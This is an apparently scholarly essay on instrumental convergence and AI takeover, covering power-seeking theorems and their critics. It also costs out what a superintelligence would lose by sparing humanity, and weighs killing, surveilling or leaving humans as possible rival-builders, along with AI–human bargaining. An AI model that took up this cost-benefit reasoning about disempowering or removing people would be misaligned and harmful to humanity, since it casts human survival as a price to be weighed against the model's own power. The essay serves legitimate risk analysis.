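Turner later called the work "practically irrelevant to alignment" in a note added to the companion post in May 2023, because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. He still considers its narrow technical claims correct. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already dropped the assumption that agents act optimally, since a trained system need not even come close to maximising its reward. They found a similar tendency in many other kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing the target readily redirects the behaviour.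 Near-optimal action is a more plausible assumption for a superintelligent optimiser than for present systems. The assumption that its goals resemble randomly drawn rewards is more doubtful, and most of the criticism concerns it.

### Does avoiding shutdown lead to taking over?

Thorstad objects that the argument involves "premise shifting", because the theorem supports a different step from the one that needs support. The theorem suggests that an AI trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. This is a reply to people who think we could simply do that, but it is no reason to think the AI would be trying to disempower anyone. POWER is the ability to achieve one's own goals, and an agent might want it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

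Turner and colleagues could try to close this gap by arguing that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as it can and stopping humans from interfering. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that removing humans might also close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Extinction is also hard to undo, while an agent that leaves people alive can usually remove them later. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has some reason to wait, at least until it has a use for the space or resources people occupy.

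This objection seems right about what Turner and colleagues prove. Their theorem alone implies nothing about how an agent treats others once nobody can shut it down, and an agent with effectively all power would be in that situation.

### Dreamland and the counting of states

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options in either room, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states in Dreamland and random rewards as before, a very patient agent would choose it about 97% of the time.

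Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unappealing answers. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but defenders who choose it must give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

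The objection is correct if the theorem is used as a forecast, because what "most" goals favour depends on how finely we divide the world into states, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. Comparing the number of possible futures with living humans to the number without them has the same problem.

The Dreamland example does less to weaken the older argument from resources. An agent that wants paperclips would not go to Dreamland, no matter how many states it had, because there are no paperclips there. Goals like this depend on some feature of the physical world, and an agent with more matter and energy can usually produce more of that feature. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built this assumption into their model by making the agent's success depend on resources. Turner called it "a big assumption" in the companion post and tried to do without it, but Dreamland suggests that the conclusion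 about resources requires it. If so, instrumental convergence is a claim about goals that more resources can serve, not about every way of assigning numbers to states.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad doubts that we would learn much from counting, even if we could settle how to do it. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so the theorem would be relevant to its behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements.

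His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways of reassigning the four values favour some crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with an imperfect ability to learn values, trained on imperfect data, could likewise learn reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

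Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, so we know more about an AI's likely goals than the theorem assumes. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

As evidence that AI systems can learn moral limits, Thorstad cites a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do, because under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand human morality well without giving it any weight.

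The permutation objection is strongest against anyone who infers from the theorem that a real superintelligence would probably be dangerous. It is weaker if we assume that the agent is indifferent to others, because such an agent lacks Thorstad's concern for the old lady. Its designers may have chosen its other goals carefully, but an agent that cared only about a good goal, such as curing cancer, could still find a use for other people's resources or bodies.

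### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Gallow is willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what would follow. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every complete way the world might go. He assumes that:

- we expect her desires to be equally well satisfied in every world;
- a given distance above that expected level is as likely as the same distance below it;
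- learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one to the other. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice, and Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, if we also assume that her desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually near the middle. The expected utility of an act with one certain result depends on a single random number, so it is extreme more often, and the highest expected utility among several acts tends to be an extreme one. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances that Sia chooses each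 are 38%, 33% and 29%, ordered from the act that leaves the least to chance to the one that leaves the most.

She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are that she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

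Finally, she favours choices that allow more choices later. If someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days and the game ends when she takes one, she takes the first prize only if she likes it better than all the others. The chance of that is one in ten.

Gallow argues that none of this amounts to a drive to exterminate anyone. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. A plan to wipe out humanity might leave much to chance, since it would depend on how humans reacted. A world without other deliberating agents might also present fewer choices. And a preference for further choices isn't the same as a preference for survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans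 begin with a round of roulette, because only roulette can lead to more decisions. If her desires make each plan about equally likely to be best, she will probably choose roulette.

From these results, Gallow concludes that random desires do not give better than even odds that Sia will promote her own survival, improve her mind, develop technology or acquire resources. The weakness of this conclusion is that none of his examples includes an action that increases what later actions can achieve, as resources and technology do. His result about pairs of acts doesn't solve this problem, because when it is applied to complete plans, any two plans can be equally likely to be the better one even when nearly all the best plans begin with the same step.

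Suppose, for example, that an agent has ten moves in which to push a marker along a line, and cares only about where the marker ends up. Each move can shift the marker one place in either direction or leave it where it is. The agent can instead spend its first move building a tool that lets each of the other nine moves shift the marker up to ten places.

Without the tool, the agent can reach 21 positions. With it, the agent can reach 181, including the original 21. If every position is equally likely to be its favourite, it has to build the tool to get there in 160 of 181 cases, or 88%. Gallow might answer that the agent could also care about how it got there. If it valued each position differently depending on whether it had built the tool, 181 of the 202 possible results, or 90%, would still involve building it. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes produces this effect,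 and it is strong here.

The example favors instrumental convergence in other ways. The tool always works and takes only one move to build. By contrast, Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources first would only delay the delivery. The example also has no other agents on the line, so it supports the view that many agents would want better tools and more resources, but not the further claim that they would take them from someone else.

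Gallow assumes that we can infer nothing about how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another, which is also hard to accept for realistic goals. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. Goals with this kind of regularity are the ones that extra resources tend to serve.

Both sides try to reason from ignorance about an agent's goals, and they get different results because they represent that ignorance differently. The relevant distribution of goals is the one that actual training would produce, and we can't derive it from a theorem. Gallow similarly calls for empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have.

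### Better than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would "promote" nearly any goal. On a common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But this definition needs a baseline for comparison, and philosophers have found it hard to choose one.

If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the post only by keeping quiet. Another possible baseline is the goal's probability just before the person acts. Sharadin imagines an academic called Artie, who will probably publish regularly and so already has a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing occasionally would give him a 75% chance. By this baseline, publishing occasionally works against his goal, even though it is far better for him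 than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's preferred solution is to compare particular actions with each other. For example, occasional publishing promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. So the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we add what the agent would do otherwise. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival, which explains promotion by how well an action fits a goal, supports the alarming conclusion.

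The point is a good corrective to sweeping claims, since taking everything may beat taking nothing and still do worse than taking half and trading for the rest. But an optimiser doesn't need a general theory of promotion to compare the options it has. In the extinction argument, those options are removing the other agents or leaving them in place. Sharadin suspects that reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources would usually be extremely weak, but even a weak reason is enough for an agent that is indifferent to the others.

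### Wanting power without wanting extinction

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that humanity's chances of surviving very powerful AI are uncomfortably low. Rory Svarc objects that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. States also want power, but they rarely try to destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

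Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this and agree that researchers are still investigating how strong instrumental convergence is. But they point out that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength, and humans probably could not deter vastly more powerful AI systems. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which even states carry a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe.

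They add that we can strengthen the case for convergence by assuming more about an AI's circumstances. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, then a desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to disaster. This is a reasonable point about how a conflict might start, but it is less relevant to what happens afterwards. An AI that held effectively all power would no longer suffer this treatment, so it would need some other reason to kill people who could not resume it.

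Svarc's comparison with states combines two reasons for restraint, deterrence and concern for others' welfare. A superintelligence with no equals would have little to fear from others, so deterrence would not restrain it. But if it placed even modest value on their welfare, that could still restrain it, because that value does not depend on how strong they are.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

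Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, but thinks the claim is often of little use for predicting what the agent will do. In his framework, which is more general than a Markov decision process, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

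He makes fewer assumptions about random goals than Gallow. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that every assignment of utilities is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even run some risk of a bad outcome to get there.

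Real choices are rarely so clear, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two ways of influencing which of ten outcomes occurs. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

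| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of making one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one it likes. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict both choices. In a world where many agents keep each other in check and must give up a lot to pursue power, instrumental convergence may therefore be of little use for predicting how any of them will behave.

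The problem of ranking disappears with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might still decline such power if its prospects were already very good or if getting it required too great a sacrifice. It might also dislike seeking power, but someone who knew nothing about its goals would have no more reason to expect that than to expect it to like seeking power.

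This case matters most for the fate of other agents, because a superintelligence that could secure effectively all power, or already had it, would be near the top of the scale. Different kinds of power are hard to compare, but at that level this difficulty would give us little reason to expect the superintelligence to stop short of taking full control or to hand it back. Tarsney gives no precise probability, but remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

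He leaves open whether seeking power means taking it away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Humans would object to many of the things an indifferent superintelligence might do with the Earth, so it would have near-absolute power only if they could not stop it.

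That makes disempowerment a likely result for a wide range of goals, but it does not make extinction equally likely. An agent with near-absolute power can keep people alive, and killing people who cannot resist it would add very little to its control. It would have reason to kill them only for the resources they use or any risk they still pose.

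## What would it cost to spare an inhabited planet?

A superintelligence with effectively all power would have to give up some resources to keep humans alive. We can estimate how much, but the amount depends on whether it spares a habitable Earth, human bodies in a shelter, or only scans of human brains. Its importance also depends on the AI's plans, since a resource that matters a great deal to an AI hurrying to build its first factories may hardly matter to one planning for billions of years.

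### Sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's distance *d* it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The fraction of the Sun's light that hits Earth is therefore:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

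People need far less than that. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. Growing their food takes more energy, because crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food. Their machines use about 12 trillion watts, according to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

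| What the AI leaves for people | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity's present energy use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Light for crops, at 1% efficiency | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Keeping people alive under lamps would thus take about two thousand times less energy than leaving Earth its sunlight.

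### Energy stored in living things

An AI could also burn the biosphere for energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day, though he says he had not done the calculation for years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that give the same ratio. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and the plants and other living matter there contain about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. These figures support Soares's estimate, but they are hardly an independent check, since he co-wrote the paper that quotes them.

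The biosphere on Earth's land, which covers about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, holds roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules of energy. An AI limited to humanity's present power supply would need 40 years to collect that much. If it had covered the land with perfectly efficient solar panels, it would need ten days. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 microseconds. The biosphere is therefore most valuable as fuel to an AI that has just begun to expand.

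### How growth could kill without intent

Redwood Research expects that humans would probably die as a by-product of industrial expansion if an AI had effectively all power and no motive to keep them alive.

One threat to an inhabited planet is the loss of its sunlight to a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors that orbit a star and together catch most of its light. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong suggests taking Mercury apart to build one around the Sun. If half of Mercury's mass were usable, it would make a shell about half a millimetre thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which is more than enough because most of the swarm would be thin mirrors. An ambitious AI could use that energy to spread beyond the solar system. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a star-spanning civilisation could fairly easily launch a project to settle the entire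 reachable universe.

People on Earth might notice little until late in the construction. If the swarm doubled in area every year, Earth would still receive about 94% of its sunlight four years before completion, and would lose the rest over those four years.

Whether the biosphere would freeze, as Soares expects, depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. Machines that run on sunlight eventually give off nearly all of its energy as infrared radiation. If the swarm lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive roughly as much energy as before. But plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis, so harvests would fail and most people would starve even if the planet stayed warm.

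Waste heat from industry on Earth could kill people sooner. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the economy after AI can do human work, gives a headline estimate that an economy of self-replicating machines would double in size roughly every year. Suppose that energy use doubled with it, starting from today's 12 trillion watts, and that all of it took place on Earth. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which gives a rough idea of the warming:

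- After seven doublings, industry would release about 1.3% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. This would warm the surface by just under 1°C.
- After thirteen doublings, it would release about 80% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 60°C.

These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. An AI would probably move much of its industry into space before the thirteenth doubling, because its machines would also need cooling. But machines can tolerate much more heat than people, so an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop at a temperature people could survive.

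The AI might also dismantle the planet. Lifting all of Earth's matter out of its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, or roughly a week of the Sun's entire output. Mercury would take less than an hour and a half of that output. Earth also takes more energy per kilogram, so the AI would probably not start there, but with a completed swarm it would have enough energy to do it. If the AI left Earth intact, it would give up matter equal to about three millionths of the Sun's mass.

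### A gap in a moving swarm

An AI that wanted to preserve Earth's sunlight could leave a gap in the swarm. The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ holds only if the gap always points exactly at Earth and lets through only the light that Earth would receive. This is difficult with orbiting collectors, because those at Mercury's distance circle the Sun about four times for each orbit Earth makes.

Over a year, the line from the Sun to Earth sweeps out a thin ring around the swarm. Keeping this ring clear would mean giving up a fraction *R*/*d* of the sphere, about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is nearly 100,000 times the fraction of sunlight that Earth receives at any moment.

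Even this figure is too low, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and a collector that blocks any part of its disc takes some of Earth's light. To keep the full disc visible from Earth all year, the clear ring at Mercury's distance would have to cover about 0.7% of the sphere. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors couldn't stay out of the ring and would have to turn edge-on to the Sun each time they passed through it. If they turned only when they would otherwise block Earth's light, the loss would fall to about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light.

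The AI could avoid most of this loss by closing the gap and lighting Earth artificially. If only a tenth of the energy used for lighting reached Earth as light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. The lighting would need constant upkeep, so people's survival would depend on the AI continuing to want to maintain it.

### Delay

Ord estimates that a civilisation leaving Earth could reach at least 10²¹ stars. An AI that planned to use them all would lose almost nothing by giving up 0.7% of the Sun's light. It would lose more if sparing people slowed its expansion. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interview for the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not fly away and ignore humans, because using up the energy on Earth's surface first would let it colonise the universe slightly earlier.

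The start date matters because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that a probe that leaves too late can never reach them, even at nearly the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and Ord calculates that about three of them pass out of reach each year. He estimates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion per year, or one part in 5,000 over a million years. The other rows of the table follow by proportion.

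| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 part in 44 trillion |
| 2 days | 1 part in 900 billion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It estimates that this would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment as well would use more, but probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (scanned brains running on computers) might use about a trillionth.

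These figures are consistent with Ord's. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, so the first estimate has plenty of room for error. A loss of one trillionth corresponds to a delay of just under two days. That seems a reasonable time to scan people before using the planet freely, though nobody knows how long the scanning would take.

The estimate of a month is a guess. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year, but he adds that it depends on details of very rapid growth that are hard to predict. The conclusion doesn't require an accurate guess, because the delay would have to last more than five years before an AI lost a billionth of the reachable universe.

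The other losses look small when converted into time. If launching the probes took a full year of the Sun's output, leaving a clear ring in the swarm would add about two and a half days. Stars also burn fuel during any delay, but a star like the Sun uses only about one ten-billionth of its lifetime supply each year. And if an AI would spend years improving its probes anyway, sparing people might not delay the launch. Ord notes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion.

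Ord's calculations assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate. If that model is wrong, these limits may not apply. The speed of the probes matters much less, since the proportional losses are about the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

### A low price is not a motive

The same losses sound enormous in absolute terms. Ord estimates that thousands of stars pass out of reach every second. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible and had no interest in humans would not wait even one second for their sake, however small a fraction of the total it would lose.

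Yudkowsky makes this point with a comparison to Bernard Arnault. He chose $77 because it is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. On that scale, a month's delay would cost Arnault less than $3, and a permanently clear ring in the swarm more than $1 billion.

Yudkowsky imagines Arnault spending $77 at a time on random things until his money runs out. Arnault would buy fewer than three billion things, and there are far more than three billion ways to spend $77, so he would be very unlikely to buy any particular one. Similarly, an AI with vast resources and many arbitrary interests would be unlikely to preserve humans unless something in its goals or training directed it towards them.

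The analogy assumes an agent with no interest in the purchase, so it is not evidence that a real AI would have no interest in sparing people. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing them, a very weak motive could be enough. Suppose the AI values the reachable universe in proportion to the share it gets, and the only gain from removing people is avoiding a month's delay. Then *c*, the net gain from removing them, is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI that gave human survival a weight *w* of one billionth would value it at about 60 times *c*.

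In the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI would care even that much.

An AI that cared barely enough to give up the minimum resources needed to keep people alive would not preserve much else. Redwood Research warns that such an AI might keep people in a shelter and still destroy the biosphere. If uploading people satisfied its goal, it might do that instead because it would take fewer resources. Exactly what the AI wanted to preserve would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

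### What raises the price

Impatience is the factor that most easily increases what an AI would lose by sparing an inhabited planet. If an AI values everything 1% less for each year it is delayed, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of the value it could get, which is 50 million times what a patient AI would lose. Redwood Research is concerned about AIs that would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and a discount rate of only about 0.001% a year is enough to cause that loss. An AI with that rate would still look extremely patient by human standards. The claim that an AI would lose less than a billionth by sparing people therefore holds only if the AI has almost no preference for sooner over later. Redwood adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal from humans, which makes this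 case somewhat less likely.

Some goals have a similar effect because they concern only a small part of the universe. An AI that cared only about the solar system would gain nothing from distant galaxies, so sparing Earth would mean giving up a much larger share of what it could gain. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. That AI would have to give up most of what it wanted in order to spare the planet.

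An AI could also lose far more from a short delay if it were racing a rival. Suppose two equal rivals double their industry every year and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one stops for a month to protect people, its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, a loss of nearly 3% of what it would have had. A single AI with no rival would lose less than a billionth as much from the same delay. The loss could be greater if the larger AI could defeat the smaller one. Competition also makes it hard for anyone to hold back from fast growth, according to Forethought's interview.

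Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. Even rival AIs would lose little if they all agreed to wait, since a month's delay for everyone would leave their shares unchanged. The danger arises when they can't make or enforce such an agreement.

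Sparing Earth might also require a larger sacrifice because an AI would depend on the planet at first. Its first factories, power supplies and mines would be here, and its first solar collectors might compete with farms for land. To keep warming from waste heat below 1°C, it would have to limit industry on Earth to about 130 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use doubled every year from its present level, industry would reach that limit in seven years. The AI would then have to slow down if it could not yet build quickly in space. A delay of a year or two would still reduce a patient AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth if it had no rivals, but an impatient AI, or one in a race, might lose more than a weak motive to spare Earth would justify.

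Sparing humans would also take some effort to arrange. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations almost never get round to very low-priority goals, even those that need very few resources, because each one takes some attention to plan and carry out. A superintelligence running a huge industrial expansion might be much better at this, and Redwood thinks it unlikely that an AI would care slightly about humans and never act on it. It would have to act early, though, because it could not bring back people who died before it got round to protecting them.

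## Would weaker agents be removed because they might become a threat?

A superintelligence might destroy people to be safe from them, even if it had no use for Earth's resources. Soares gives this as a second reason to expect extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humans who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could threaten the first even if humans themselves could not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to protect everything it owns against whatever they might build. It could try to detect and stop every such project, but clever people would keep looking for ways around the surveillance.

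If people might become a threat, removing them also reduces the AI's risk, which adds a term to *c*, its net gain from removing them. Estimates that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth include resources and delay but omit this risk. An AI with a small preservation goal might accept a month's delay to spare people but still kill them because it considered them dangerous.

### Killing, watching or leaving alone

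An AI that holds effectively all power has three broad ways to deal with people who might build a rival. It can compare these options by how much it would expect to lose under each. To do this, it multiplies the chance that people later do serious harm by the share of everything it values that it would then lose, and adds what it would lose by carrying out the option.

| Option | Cost to the AI | Remaining risk | When it is cheapest |
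|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | A campaign against people who resist, and the loss of any work they do for the AI | Survivors, or a failed attempt that unites people against it | The AI is weak, rushed or at war, and no longer needs people |
| Disarm and watch | Guards and sensors for as long as people exist | A secret project that escapes the guards | The AI already has machines everywhere |
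| Leave alone | Almost nothing at first | An open attempt to build a rival | The AI's lead is so long that no newcomer could hurt it |

Watching weaker agents would take few resources. One commenter on Soares's post imagines several superintelligent police for every human and argues that running them would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. Even if each of eight billion people had ten guards using 1,000 watts each, the total would be 8 × 10¹³ watts, or about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output.

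The remaining risk could matter more than the guards. Christiano, in his comment on the post, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. Suppose both figures are at their upper limits. If "serious trouble" meant losing a thousandth of everything the AI valued, the guards and the risk together would reduce its expected value by about two trillionths. If it meant losing everything, they would reduce it by about a billionth, enough to cancel a preservation goal with a weight of one billionth. Whether a tiny amount of care would protect people therefore depends on how much damage a human-built rival could do.

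That damage should shrink with time. An AI whose industry doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, so a rival that started then would be far behind. Once the first AI had sent probes to other galaxies at close to the speed of light, a newcomer on Earth could not overtake them. A small rival might still break into the larger AI's computers. But most of the danger falls in the AI's early years, when it is also least able to watch everyone.

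Disarmament would also be easiest in those years, because training a leading AI system now takes large data centres and chips that only a few factories can make. It would get harder if people learned to build such systems with less computing power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a mind of human ability does not need a data centre. Guards might eventually have to look for something the size of a laptop, and keep looking for as long as there were people. The strongest consideration on Soares's side is that killing everyone would end the search.

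His argument is weaker if the AI needs strong defences anyway, for example against faulty copies of itself, other AIs or aliens. Guarding against humans as well would then take little extra effort. The AI also wouldn't need to kill anyone if it could take away people's ability to build a rival, so the argument supports disempowerment more strongly than extinction.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

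People who can threaten an AI may also be able to bargain with it. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of such bargaining in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over and both sides would do better to agree to the likely result without fighting.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock of resources with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise humans do. Fighting also leaves the AI worse off by *a* and humans by *h*, whoever wins. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. Any deal that gives the AI a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h* is better than war for both of them.

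| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | AI's share in a deal | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% to 70% | 30% to 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 98.9% to 99.1% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

Fearon proves that some such range always exists if the two sides agree on the odds, neither likes to gamble, and they can divide what they are fighting over. In the second row, the range is only a fifth of a percentage point wide. It would be wider if humans dreaded war more than the AI did, as they would if losing meant extinction, but only because they would accept less. The most they can get in a deal is (1 − *p*) + *a*, the AI's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting, which falls towards zero as the AI gets stronger.

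Even a tiny share of the AI's resources might be enough to keep people alive. Sparing them would probably delay a patient AI by less than a month, which would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the universe it could reach. If humans had even a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a war for everything, the AI would gain by accepting that delay to avoid the war. So a deal that kept people alive could be worthwhile for the AI even if they had almost no bargaining power. Reaching the deal and getting both sides to keep it is harder than making it worthwhile.

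### Bluffs and broken promises

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational opponents fight when a better deal exists. One is private information. In the first row of the table, suppose humans wrongly believe they have a 70% chance of winning, when the AI knows it is 40%. The humans will refuse any share below 60% and the AI will refuse any share below 50%, so no division can satisfy both.

Telling the truth may not solve this, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in human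 defences would face the same problem, since people could repair the flaw once they knew about it.

The other reason is that neither side can bind itself to a promise. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, they cannot trust each other. People often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish a cheat next time, but a victim killed in the first betrayal cannot punish the killer.

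An advantage in striking first can therefore rule out every stable deal. In the first row, suppose the AI would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% if humans did. Humans would have to give the AI at least 65% to be sure it would not attack, but the AI could take no more than 55% if it wanted to be sure humans would not attack.

A shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is bluffing or would gain from surprise. Suppose the resources yield one unit each year, and each side values each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so keeping the whole yield forever is worth ten units today. A war would take half a unit from each side. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on.

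Fighting now is worth 6.5 units to humans and 2.5 to the AI. Both would prefer to split the yield 70 to 30 forever, which is worth 7 to humans and 3 to the AI. But from next year the AI could demand 95% of the yield, because humans would then do no better by fighting. Humans who foresee this expect at most 1.45 units from peace, even if the AI gives them the first year's entire yield, so they attack now. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining breakdown. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the idea to states that might strike a rival before it gets superintelligence.

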